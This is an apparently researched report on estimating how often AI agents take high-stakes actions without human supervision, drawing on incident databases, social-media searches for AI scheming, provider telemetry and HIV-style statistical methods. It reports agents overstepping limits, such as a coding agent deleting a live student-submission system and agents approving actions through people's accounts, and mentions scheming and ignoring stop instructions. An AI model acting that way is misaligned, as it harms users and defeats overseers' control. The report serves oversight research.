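Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 self-driving incidents that the AI Incident Database had compiled from 565 media reports. They compared the monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025 with the collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The database never listed more than 4 incidents in a month, while the department received as many as 22 reports.

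The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays in media reporting raised it only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to classify every month into phases such as "rapid expansion". The classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. A search for abrupt changes found five in the mandatory reports and three in the media series, and only two coincided.

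The comparison is somewhat unfair to the media reports, which appear to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge. Neither kind belongs in the state's data on autonomous testing. The paper also gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, although its dates span only 74. Still, someone with only the media series would have missed most of the changes in the mandatory reports.

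Mileage is equally important for interpreting the counts. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it doesn't establish that the cars became safer. For agents, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of high-stakes actions they take, which no authority collects.

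Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the individual reports can do better than an automatic analysis of the counts. When they read the reports themselves, they identified events such as the company Cruise arriving on California's roads in 2022 and withdrawing in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this isn't a fair test of what experts could infer about agents, whose history nobody knows.

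If its reports are true, an incident database gives a minimum for the harm that occurred, but that minimum may be far below the actual number and its trend may be misleading. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching incidents for 2024, each involving one person. The 12 they found for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because some described very large groups of users. The database total therefore rose at least 5,000-fold, while the researchers' estimate from usage data rose by two thirds.

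### Registries of agents' mistakes

Collections that focus on agents have the same limits. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records of incidents and of demonstrated weaknesses. They warn that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". The registry is a sample of what people disclose, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. The researchers acknowledge a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

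Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those where the agent needed approval and 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. This gap is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because the two groups contain different types of records. Of the 25 records with approval, 23 came from researchers demonstrating or disclosing a weakness, which rarely harms anyone, while more than half of the fully autonomous records came from actual use. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave every level of autonomy the same mix of record types, the share with real harm ranged only from 34% to 45%. Even those figures depend on very few cases with approval.

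Companies that publish more about their agents' faults will appear more often in incident catalogues. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three were in an OpenAI blog post. According to the catalogue, companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

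### Searching social media for incidents

Journalists and companies can take months to report an incident. Instead of waiting for their reports, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence of scheming. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's users or developers. They also included related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction to stop.

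The researchers' search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. It collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap AI model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Combining posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

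Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, so a general rise in discussion of scheming doesn't fully explain the trend. But the researchers had no data on agent use, which may have grown just as fast, because several new agents and agent frameworks came out during those months. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong.

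Errors by the scoring model could account for many of the incidents. Only 0.5% of the posts it scored reached 5, so if it wrongly gave that score to 0.2% of the others, about 365 of the 895 would be false. The researchers found that the model agreed well with human scores on 52 selected posts, but that is too few posts to establish such a low error rate.

The method also covers only people who post on X, many of whom work in technology, and company employees may not be free to share what their agents did. But it can reveal a new kind of failure within minutes. One user reported that a coding agent had deleted a live system containing two and a half years of students' submissions. A single report like this is enough to show that such a failure is possible, and it could prompt a provider to search its logs for others.

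### Comparing traces with providers' figures

Evidence from outside a provider's systems can help analysts judge whether the provider's data apply more widely. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February 2026 study. In Stein's data, software and IT account for 90% of server downloads and, in a check covering January to August 2025, about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery. Software appears to be the largest field by all three measures, but the figures differ too much for an analyst to use any one of them as the population weight for software.

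Traces can also expose a problem in a provider's trend. Suppose a provider reports that people approved 90% of its coding agents' releases in each quarter of a year, while the share of the agents' pull requests without human review rose from 30% to 50% in a fixed set of public projects. Public projects may have changed while private ones did not. Or agents may have begun to submit approvals through people's accounts, as they did at Bashi AI, and the provider may be counting these as human. A small audit of the approvals could show which explanation is right.

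None of these traces is enough to estimate how many high-stakes actions agents take unsupervised. Suppose people download payment servers 100,000 times in a month. If each download leads to one payment and 10% of payments go through without human approval, agents make 10,000 unsupervised payments. If each download leads to 100 payments and half go through without approval, they make 5 million. Nobody has measured the number of payments per download or the share made without approval for agents in general. The organisations in a sentinel panel could measure both for their own agents, which would at least show whether downloads rise and fall with the number of payments.

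## What data providers could supply

Providers could count much of what analysts now have to guess, because their products already generate much of the data needed. Claude Code and Codex can both export a record of each tool call and approval through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Customers have to turn this export on and they choose where the records go, and Anthropic never receives the ones from Claude Code.

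Providers do receive separate, less detailed records. Claude Code sends Anthropic usage metrics that contain no code or file paths. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes anonymous metrics that Codex sends to OpenAI by default, partly to show which features and settings people use. Anthropic has published the share of sessions that start with permission prompts bypassed, so it can evidently already track some permission settings.

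These fields would be the most useful for estimating unsupervised high-stakes action:

| Field | What it helps correct | Do Claude Code and Codex record it? | Privacy cost | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | False trends when defaults change | Both | Low | High for the setting, low for whether anyone is watching |
| Who or what approved the action | Misclassified supervision | Both, in different categories | Low | Good for an answer to a prompt, poor for saved approvals |
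| Tool name and type | Misjudged stakes; choice of calls to audit | Both, but Claude Code hides the names of tools that customers add | Medium | High for the name, low for the effect |
| Session link | Double counting; missed approvals | Both | Medium, because it reveals how a person works | High within one product |
| Interruption | Missed live monitoring | Partly: both log refused requests | Low | High if present, but absence shows little |
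| Account tenure | Changes in the mix of users | Claude Code exports identifiers that help to estimate it | Low in broad bands | Good for personal accounts, poor for shared ones |
| Customer sector | Unrepresentative customers | Claude Code customers can add a label | Medium, because a small sector may identify a customer | Medium |
| Test or production | Tests counted as real actions | Codex has a label; Claude Code customers can add one | Low | Low unless someone checks it |
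| Outcome | Actions that never took effect | Both log whether the tool call succeeded | Low for success, high for the real effect | High for success, low for the real effect |

### Why the same field can mean different things

The source of an approval is the most important field, but its values are easy to misread. Suppose a Claude Code user approves a payment command and chooses not to be asked about it again. In an interactive terminal session, the log records the user as the source of that approval and the configuration as the source for later uses of the command. Non-interactive sessions and Anthropic's Cowork product record the user as the source for both. If the agent makes 200 payments after one such choice, an analyst would find one human approval in the terminal log and 200 in Cowork's.

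"Configuration" also covers company policy, inherently safe tools, and decisions by auto mode's classifier. Newer versions of Claude Code record the classifier's verdict and the permission mode for each call, but Anthropic's *Monitoring* listed neither field in September 2026, and analysts can't add them to older logs. Anthropic explains that a list of safe tools and users' own rules allow most actions before they reach the classifier, so many calls will still have no verdict, and a missing verdict doesn't mean that a person decided.

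The permission mode matters because Anthropic keeps changing the default. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, not just in Claude Code.

Unless a customer turns on detailed logging, Claude Code logs every tool from the customer's own MCP servers under the same name, so reading a calendar looks the same as paying a supplier. Detailed logging can expose commands and file paths. It would be less intrusive for customers to label each tool by what it can do, such as read data, change records, send messages or move money.

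Risk ratings from Codex's automatic reviewer could serve as a measure of stakes. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can give a request a risk level and assess whether the user authorised it. But it reviews only actions that need approval, so the ratings would not cover anything the agent may do without approval.

Claude Code keeps separate totals for the time a user spends interacting and the time the agent spends working, which an analyst could compare to detect live monitoring. An hour of agent work with no user activity suggests that nobody was watching, although someone may have watched without typing.

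Labels that separate tests from real work are particularly unreliable. Codex customers can mark their exported records as development, staging (final testing before release) or production, but the default is development. An analyst who removed all records marked as development would also discard real work from customers who never changed the default.

Tenure data can also be wrong. When Claude Code connects through a cloud reseller, it identifies the user only by a random number stored on the computer. If the user deletes the file that holds this number, Claude Code creates a new number, and an experienced engineer would look like a beginner.

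Changes to the software can also create false trends. When a permission request failed for technical reasons, older versions of Claude Code recorded it as a refusal by the user, while newer versions attribute it to the configuration. Anthropic also added a detailed "safety event" and withdrew it within a few versions. Any dataset should therefore include the software version.

### What each party can see

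| Vantage point | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's own agent product | Whole sessions, permission settings, approvals and interruptions | Reviews in other systems; users who turn off telemetry; other companies' agents |
| A provider's public API | Tool calls and their context, from thousands of customers in many fields | Which requests belong together; approvals in customers' software; whether an action took effect |
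| A cloud reseller, such as Amazon Bedrock | Its customers' use of models from several companies | Content it doesn't store; approvals that customers don't export to it |
| An organisation's gateway | Requests to every provider that staff reach through it | Agents that bypass it; approvals that the agent's software doesn't export |
| A provider serving a zero-retention customer | Each request while the model is answering it | Stored content that someone could label or audit later |
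| An organisation running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download | Whatever the organisation chooses to log | All use elsewhere |

When a customer uses Claude's desktop app through a cloud reseller, the app sends conversation content only to the service the customer has chosen. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* explains that Anthropic still receives crash reports and product analytics unless the customer disables them. The reseller may hold more data. For example, AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* shows how customers can send Codex's measurements of tool calls and approvals to Amazon's monitoring service.

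The maker of an agent product can sometimes see activity that the maker of the model can't. For example, OpenAI may receive anonymous metrics from Codex even when Codex uses a model on the user's own computer. These metrics could help count private use. But they contain only the name of Codex's internal tool, such as "shell", and not the command, so listing a folder and deleting a database would look the same.

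For zero-retention customers, a provider could classify each action while processing it, add one to a running total and discard the content. That would need the customer's agreement, and nobody could check the labels afterwards. The provider could measure the classifier's errors only on customers whose data it keeps, and those customers' agents may do different work.

Organisations can compare these vantage points directly. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic added fields to Claude Code's exported records that show which company serves the model and whether the traffic goes to a custom address, as it would with many gateways. Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000 high-stakes actions, 600 through Anthropic's own service, where 10% are unsupervised, and 400 through a reseller, where 25% are. Anthropic's records would show 10% unsupervised, but the organisation's overall share is 16%. The odds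 that an unsupervised action is in Anthropic's records are a third of the odds for a supervised one. Analysts could use odds ratios like this one, instead of guesses, to choose a range for the sensitivity analysis.

### Linking requests into sessions

The public API covers far more kinds of agent than Claude Code does, but Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to group API requests into sessions. One customer may run thousands of agents through the same account, so requests that arrive together may be unrelated. The conversation history in each request offers some clues, but an agent may shorten its history to save space or hand part of the work to a sub-agent that starts a new history.

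Without a link between an agent's requests, an analyst might miss an approval that came two requests before a payment, and can't tell whether 100 unsupervised calls came from one agent or 100 different agents.

The simplest solution is for the agent's software to attach the same random identifier to every request in a session. Claude Code began doing this in March 2026 so that gateways could group its requests without reading their content, according to beagleworks' *Claude Code CHANGELOG Viewer*. Providers could offer an equivalent to every API customer. Customers would have a reason to use it because it would also help them trace errors and costs.

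Some customers wouldn't add session identifiers, and some might use the same one for everything. A provider could detect this reuse by looking for sessions that never end or contain unrelated tasks. It should report what share of calls have a usable identifier, since customers who add one are probably more careful about oversight. The identifiers should expire so that nobody can use them to track a person for years.

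### Publishing counts without exposing customers

Providers can publish statistics about agents without letting anyone read the sessions, but each layer of privacy protection makes rare categories harder to count. Suppose eight hospitals each have an agent that makes 250 unsupervised changes to drug doses in a quarter, for a total of 2,000.

A provider might first use a model to replace each session with a short summary that omits names and other private details. If a fifth of the summaries also omit the fact that nobody approved the change, only 1,600 cases remain recognisable.

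Next, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model describes each cluster. If 600 of the remaining cases end up in a larger cluster about updating patient records, the dose-changing cluster has 1,000.

The provider then removes clusters with too few customers, because a cluster from a single hospital might identify that hospital. A minimum of ten customers would exclude the eight hospitals' cluster, just as small clusters were excluded from Anthropic's February study.

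The last layer, differential privacy, adds random noise to the published numbers so that nobody can work out much about any one customer from them. Under the standard definition, adding or removing one customer's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. If each customer can add at most k to a count, the usual method adds noise that, in 95 of 100 releases, falls within:

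±3 × k / ε

With ε = 1, these are the results for the eight hospitals if the provider counts their actions directly and labels them all correctly:

| What the provider counts | Most that one hospital can add | True total | Usual range of the published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with at least one case | 1 | 8 | 5 to 11 |
| Actions | 500 | 2,000 | 500 to 3,500 |
| Actions | 100 | 2,000 | 500 to 1,100 |

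Lowering the limit from 500 to 100 reduces the noise but makes the estimate far too low, because the provider then ignores 150 actions from each hospital. For a category with 200,000 actions spread over many customers, noise of 1,500 would be less than 1% of the total.

Publishing more often makes the noise larger relative to each count. If the provider divides both ε and the limit per hospital evenly over 13 weeks, each weekly count of about 150 actions gets as much noise as the quarterly count of 2,000.

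Random noise is the easiest of these four sources of error to handle, because the provider can publish its exact distribution and analysts can widen their ranges to match. They can't make that adjustment for a cluster that is missing from the data. A provider should therefore count cases by a fixed definition instead of waiting for them to form a cluster, combine small sectors, and publish one total for everything it has suppressed. It could also let a trusted outside researcher see the small categories under confidentiality rules.

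### Agent identifiers and activity logs

A provider's data would be more useful if other organisations could recognise the same actions. Anthropic's February study cites Chan and colleagues (2024), who assessed how agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible. An identifier would accompany an agent's requests to outside services, so a bank could tell that an agent had made a payment and which deployment was responsible.

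If each action also carried a unique reference and an approval record, analysts could match actions across lists for capture-recapture, and the bank could count unsupervised payments itself. The identifier should be a random code that changes regularly, and a body independent of the bank and the provider should hold the key, so that companies can't use the identifier to build customer profiles.

But the agents most likely to act unsupervised may be the least likely to carry an identifier. Their operators may remove the identifier because many websites block agents that have one, or may never add one to software they wrote themselves. A service that counted every unidentified payment as a person's would then underestimate the share made by agents.

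The problem with activity logs, by contrast, is cost. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Keeping every model call, reasoning step and interaction would be impractical, and the data would be scattered among companies that don't share it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging the riskiest deployments most heavily, and point out that network engineers already save money by recording only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000.

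As with audits, sampling every call at the same rate would miss most rare cases. If 500 of a million tool calls were unsupervised high-stakes actions, a sample of one call in 1,000 would usually contain one or none. Suppose 20,000 of the calls use tools that can move money or delete data. Logging all of those and one in 1,000 of the others would take about 21,000 records, or 2% of all calls, and would catch every case that involves those tools. Each record from the sampled group would represent 1,000 calls, so a single case there would add 1,000 to the estimate. Sampling more of the calls whose risk is unclear would make the estimate depend less on single cases.

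Srikumar and Nguyen also call for a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with limits on who can see the records and for how long. Measuring supervision would also require a record of who approved each action and when.

### Four routes to access

#### Voluntary reports

Voluntary reports are the quickest route, and Anthropic's study shows how much a provider can learn this way. But the company notes that it has the data because it chose to build the infrastructure. It can also choose which results to publish and when to stop. OpenAI already uses its own staff's Codex logs to track changes in adoption and how often its network restrictions block an action or prompt the user. It could publish those figures without asking any customer's permission.

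#### Shared definitions

Reports from several companies are comparable only if they count the same things. Codex and Claude Code record approval by a model differently, for example. gabec-openai (2026), in *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*, describes a March 2026 change to Codex that gives such approvals their own value. In Claude Code, they appear as a configuration decision with a separate classifier verdict. Analysts could match the two products roughly as follows:

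| Shared category | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved this action | User choice at a prompt, in an interactive session | User |
| Another model approved it | Configuration, with a classifier verdict of "allow" | Automated reviewer |
| A rule or setting allowed it | Configuration, with no verdict | Configuration |
| Approval prompts were off | "Bypass permissions" mode | Approval policy of "never" |

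The last category isn't exactly the same in both products, because Codex can still restrict an agent's access to files and the network even when it never asks for approval. The match also depends on neither company changing its settings.

The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab* is a public pool of 665,453 steps taken by Claude and Codex agents. It uses the same units for both and separates steps that a user started from those that a tool's result triggered. Analysts could test shared definitions on it by checking whether two people label the same session alike, but they can't use it to estimate how common a behavior is among all users.

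Combining companies' results also requires each company's total number of high-stakes actions. If 10% of one company's 900 million high-stakes actions are unsupervised, and 30% of another's 100 million, the combined share is 12%. A simple average would give 20%. The companies could give their totals to a neutral body that publishes only the combined share.

#### Independent staff inside companies

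Outsiders working inside a company could examine data that it can't release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

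If their agreement allows it, people with this kind of access could check a random sample of the provider's labels, count actions that are both high-stakes and unsupervised, and look at the small categories missing from public results. These arrangements would not cover other model providers or many of the organisations that run agents.

Redaction limits what outsiders can learn from a provider's data. In METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The unsupervised share of high-stakes actions is less valuable to a competitor than details of research methods, but a company might still want to hide an embarrassing result. The company and the assessor should therefore agree on exactly which figures to publish before anyone calculates them.

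#### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the necessary records. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 generally require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires suppliers to monitor how the systems perform after sale. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee the systems effectively.

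The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act. These articles won't produce the missing estimate, because they don't require anyone to publish the share of actions that went unsupervised, and many coding and invoice agents probably don't count as high-risk. But authorities can request a company's logs, and a standard log format would let them calculate the share for the systems the Act covers.

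US state laws cover usage data even less. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California already requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). None of these requirements includes a count of ordinary agent actions. An Illinois auditor might ask for usage data as evidence that a company follows its safety framework, but that wouldn't make the data public.

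A law could require companies to count and report how many high-stakes actions each method of supervision covers, while leaving them free to choose the methods. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular methods, because requiring a person to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

### Why providers might refuse

Customer confidentiality is the strongest reason for a provider to refuse to share data. OpenAI advises Codex customers to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive, since they can contain source code or private data. But the permission mode and the source of an approval reveal very little about the content of the work, and a provider could publish totals for both without releasing any prompts. If a category is so small that its total would identify a customer, the provider could combine it with others.

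A provider may also want to keep its sales and its customers' habits secret from competitors. Publishing percentages instead of totals, after a three-month delay, would remove much of the data's commercial value to competitors. Analysts would still need the totals to combine data from different providers, so a regulator or neutral body would have to hold those totals in confidence.

Liability is harder to deal with. A company that publishes a count of its customers' unsupervised medical actions may worry that a patient's lawyer will use it to show that the company knew of a danger. Legislators could bar the use of statistical reports in lawsuits while leaving the facts of each accident open to investigation. Without such protection, providers have an incentive not to count, and a voluntary system would mostly collect reports from those with reassuring results.

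Cost is a weaker objection to supplying the basic fields, which Claude Code and Codex already generate, than to conducting audits, which need trained people and help from customers.

### A minimum dataset

If providers will supply only a few things each quarter, they should start at the top of this list:

1. **High-stakes actions by type of approval.** The provider should count how many a person approved, a standing rule allowed, another model allowed, or nothing checked. It has to label stakes and approval on the same actions.
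2. **Totals and coverage.** These include all tool calls, sessions and deployments, along with the share that the provider couldn't label because of zero retention, disabled telemetry or missing session links.
3. **Audit results.** People should check random samples of flagged and unflagged actions, and the provider should publish the number checked, the errors found and the sampling rates. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days, so auditors would need to draw their samples at least monthly.
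4. **Permission mode, software version, and whether the session was interactive.** Analysts need these to separate changes in people's behaviour from changes in the product.
5. **Sector and account tenure in broad bands.** Counts for each combination would let analysts correct for the mix of customers and users.
6. **Distinct outside effects.** The provider would use session links to count these as well as tool calls.
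7. **Confirmed outcomes for a small random sample.** Customers would supply the facts that the provider's records don't show, such as reviews in other systems.

The first two items would give a rough figure for the customers visible to one provider, and the third would show how reliable that figure is. Confirmed outcomes come last because they require the most work from customers. A provider could begin with a few hundred actions a quarter, chosen mainly from those its records show as high-stakes and unsupervised.

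## A worked estimate that combines the sources

All the numbers in this example are invented so that we can check whether each correction brings the estimate closer to the truth. Nobody can check a real estimate of unsupervised agent use this way. Suppose a country has 100,000 agent deployments in one month. A deployment is a case if its agent took at least one unsupervised high-stakes action that month.

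| | Software | Other sectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases | 1,400 (2%) | 3,000 (10%) | 4,400 (4.4%) |
| Deployments in telemetry | 35,000 | 3,000 | 38,000 |
| Cases in telemetry | 700 (2%) | 180 (6%) | 880 (2.3%) |
| Deployments that the classifier flags | 973 (2.8%) | 190 (6.3%) | 1,163 (3.1%) |

Telemetry covers half the software deployments, and the share of cases is the same in that half as in the other half. In other sectors, it covers only a tenth of deployments, mostly the more careful ones. The 27,000 deployments it misses in those sectors include 2,820 cases, or 10.4%.

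The provider's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 792 of the 880 true cases in telemetry and 371 deployments that aren't cases.

### Correcting one error at a time

The analyst sees only the flags, the classifier's error rates and the size of each sector. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the flagged share for the classifier's errors:

(0.0306 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 2.3%

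This correction moves the estimate further from the true 4.4%. The classifier's errors had raised the figure by about 0.7 percentage points, which partly offset the 2.1 points lost to gaps in telemetry. The correction removes that offset but leaves the gaps.

The correction is still worth making because the two errors won't necessarily offset each other. If the provider improved the classifier's specificity to 99.9%, the uncorrected share would fall from 3.1% to 2.2% and become less accurate, even though the classifier had improved.

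Next, the analyst corrects each sector separately, which gives 2% for software and 6% for the others, and weights the results by the sectors' true sizes:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%

The remaining error comes from the non-software deployments missing from telemetry. If c is their share of cases, the analyst can assume that their odds of being a case are 1 to 2.5 times the odds for the deployments in telemetry:

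c / (1 − c) = odds ratio × 0.06 / 0.94

estimate = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × (0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × c)

With an odds ratio of 1, c is 6% and the estimate is 3.2%, and with an odds ratio of 2.5, c is 13.8% and the estimate is 5.3%. The true value falls between these estimates because the real odds ratio is about 1.8. An analyst who considered only odds ratios from 1 to 1.5 would have reported a range of 3.2% to 3.9%, which excludes the true value.

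### Which new source would help most

The range of 3.2% to 5.3% assumes that the analyst knows the classifier's error rates and the sector sizes exactly. Suppose instead that a small audit puts the specificity between 98.8% and 99.2%, and that 27,000 to 33,000 of the 100,000 deployments are outside software. The range then becomes 2.9% to 5.9%.

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, compare possible new data for an HIV estimate partly by calculating how much uncertainty would disappear if one unknown quantity became known exactly. The same approach works here:

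| New source | What it would settle | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.9% to 5.9% |
| Random audit of the log | Specificity is 99% | 3.1% to 5.6% |
| Reference survey | 30,000 deployments are outside software | 3.0% to 5.6% |
| Sentinel data from the missing deployments | 10.4% of them are cases | 4.0% to 4.8% |

Sentinel data help most because they replace the assumed odds ratio with a measurement. A real panel that provided as much information as 1,000 independently chosen deployments would put the share of cases between 8.5% and 12.3%. It would put the overall estimate between 3.5% and 5.4%, a narrower range than even a perfect audit or a perfect survey would give. With an intra-site correlation of 0.05, about 80 organisations would have to check 32 deployments each to provide that much information.

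But if only careful organisations joined and 7% of their deployments were cases, an analyst who treated the 7% as exact would report a narrow but wrong range of 3.2% to 3.8%.

A random audit of the whole population would avoid most of these problems, but it would require a complete list of deployments, and none exists. If auditors could draw 1,000 deployments from such a list and establish the facts about each, they would typically get a range of 3.1% to 5.7% without any classifier or odds ratio. With 5,000 deployments, the range would be 3.8% to 5.0%.

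The log would be useful even with a random sample. *Model-Based Geostatistics for Prevalence Mapping in Low-Resource Settings* (2015) describes work by Hedt and Pagano in which adding convenience samples to random ones gave more accurate prevalence estimates than the random samples alone. The analyst has to estimate the convenience sample's bias and adjust for it.

How much a source helps also depends on what the analyst assumes. Jackson and colleagues estimated how many men who have sex with men in London had undiagnosed HIV, partly from a survey of only 85 men. In a version of the model that relied heavily on this survey, 500 more responses would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate from 3,271 to about 2,183. In a version with strong assumptions about men whom clinics had not tested, even 1,000 more would make no noticeable difference.

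### Repeating the estimate a year later

Suppose that over the next year the provider turns on telemetry by default for more customers outside software, raising coverage there from 3,000 deployments to 9,000. Of the 6,000 newly covered deployments, 9% were already cases in the first year. In one version of the second year, nobody's behaviour changes. In another, the share of deployments outside software that are cases also grows by half in every group, from 10% to 15% overall.

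| | First year | Only coverage changes | Coverage and behaviour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of all telemetry | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Estimate corrected for the classifier and sector | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Same estimate, using only deployments covered in both years | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Truth | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% |

When only coverage changes, both the flagged share and the corrected estimate rise, although agents are no less supervised than before. Weighting by sector doesn't prevent this, but using only deployments covered in both years does.

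The UK Health Security Agency takes a similar approach to HIV. Its *Report on new HIV diagnoses in England* (2026) uses data only from clinics that reported consistently from 2020 to 2025. The agency says the figures probably understate the number of diagnoses but give an early indication of trends.

The matched deployments also understate the real rise, showing 0.9 points instead of 1.5, because the missing deployments started from a higher share. Applying the odds ratios of 1 to 2.5 to the matched deployments gives 3.2% to 5.3% in the first year and 4.1% to 7.0% in the second. These ranges overlap, but if the odds ratio is the same in both years, the share rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points. If the ratio can differ between years, the change could be from −1.2 to +3.8 points. The analyst therefore has to state which assumption the trend relies on.

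Estimates of undiagnosed HIV in England also have overlapping ranges. Presanis, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in undiagnosed HIV prevalence in England*, estimated 11,600 undiagnosed infections in 2013 (95% interval 8,300 to 17,700) and 5,900 in 2019 (4,400 to 8,700). Their model estimated all the years together, so they could directly calculate the probability of a decrease, which was 99.6%.

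If the classifier's error rates stay constant, its false alarms largely cancel in the comparison between years. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives the relation for two samples:

difference in flagged shares = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

In the matched telemetry, the flagged share rises by 0.21 points when behaviour changes. Dividing by 0.89 gives a true rise of 0.24 points within that group, before weighting by sector. But if specificity fell from 99% to 98.5%, false alarms would add about 0.5 points to the flagged share, more than twice the rise caused by the change in behaviour.

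Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest guards against such mistakes in its daily estimates of content that breaks its rules. When an alert reports a sudden change, the company relabels the same items and sends the most influential positives to experts before it accepts the change as real. It also starts correcting for false alarms once their rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the invented population, the false alarm rate is about a third of the flagged share.

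Changing the statistical model can create a false trend too. In its *HIV Action Plan monitoring and evaluation framework* (2026), UKHSA changed a model of new infections among gay and bisexual men to allow for migration, and the new estimates were about half those in its previous report. Analysts should recalculate earlier years whenever they change the method, as officials did with India's HIV estimates.

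### How national HIV estimates combine evidence

The step-by-step calculation has no good way to use a source that measures a mixture of several unknowns. Bayesian evidence synthesis, the official UK method for estimating HIV prevalence since 2005, estimates all the unknowns together. De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues (2014), in *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, start with three basic parameters for each risk group: its share of the population (ρ), the share of its members with HIV (π) and the share of those infections that doctors have diagnosed (δ). In a population of N people, the number of undiagnosed infections in the group is:

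N × ρ × π × (1 − δ)

Few sources measure a basic parameter directly. A register of patients, for example, gives the total number of diagnosed infections, which depends on all three parameters in every group. The analyst writes an equation for what each source measures, then finds the parameter values that best fit all the sources and any prior knowledge. In its 2026 report, UKHSA used this method to estimate that 6,000 adults in England had undiagnosed infections in 2024, with a 95% interval of 4,600 to 8,900.

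When there are more sources than unknowns, the sources can contradict each other. In *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013), Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues looked for contradictions among 12 sources on HIV in pregnant women. They estimated a quantity once from the source that measured it directly and once from all the others, then tested whether the two results agreed. Two sources clearly conflicted with the rest, one on the share of women who injected drugs and one on the share of those women who had HIV.

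In a rough calculation from their data, the two direct sources imply about 29 infected drug users among 102,287 pregnant women. Another source suggests that doctors had diagnosed 80% of infected drug users, which would be about 24 of the 29, but the sources on diagnosed women imply only about six. The test can't show which source is wrong, but it can help analysts decide where to look.

### The equations for agents

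For the invented population, let r be the share of deployments outside software and k the share of those that telemetry covers. Let a be the share of cases in software, b the share among the non-software deployments in telemetry, and c the share among those missing from it. The true prevalence is:

T = (1 − r) × a + r × [k × b + (1 − k) × c]

Each source measures one of these quantities or a combination of them:

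| Source | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference survey | r | 30% |
| Provider's count of deployments | k = 3,000 / (100,000 × r) | 10% |
| Audit of cases | Se | 90% |
| Audit of non-cases | Sp | 99% |
| Flags in software telemetry | Se × a + (1 − Sp) × (1 − a) | 2.78% |
| Flags in other telemetry | Se × b + (1 − Sp) × (1 − b) | 6.34% |
| Sentinel panel of missing deployments | c | 10.4% |
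| Random survey of all non-software deployments | k × b + (1 − k) × c | 10% |

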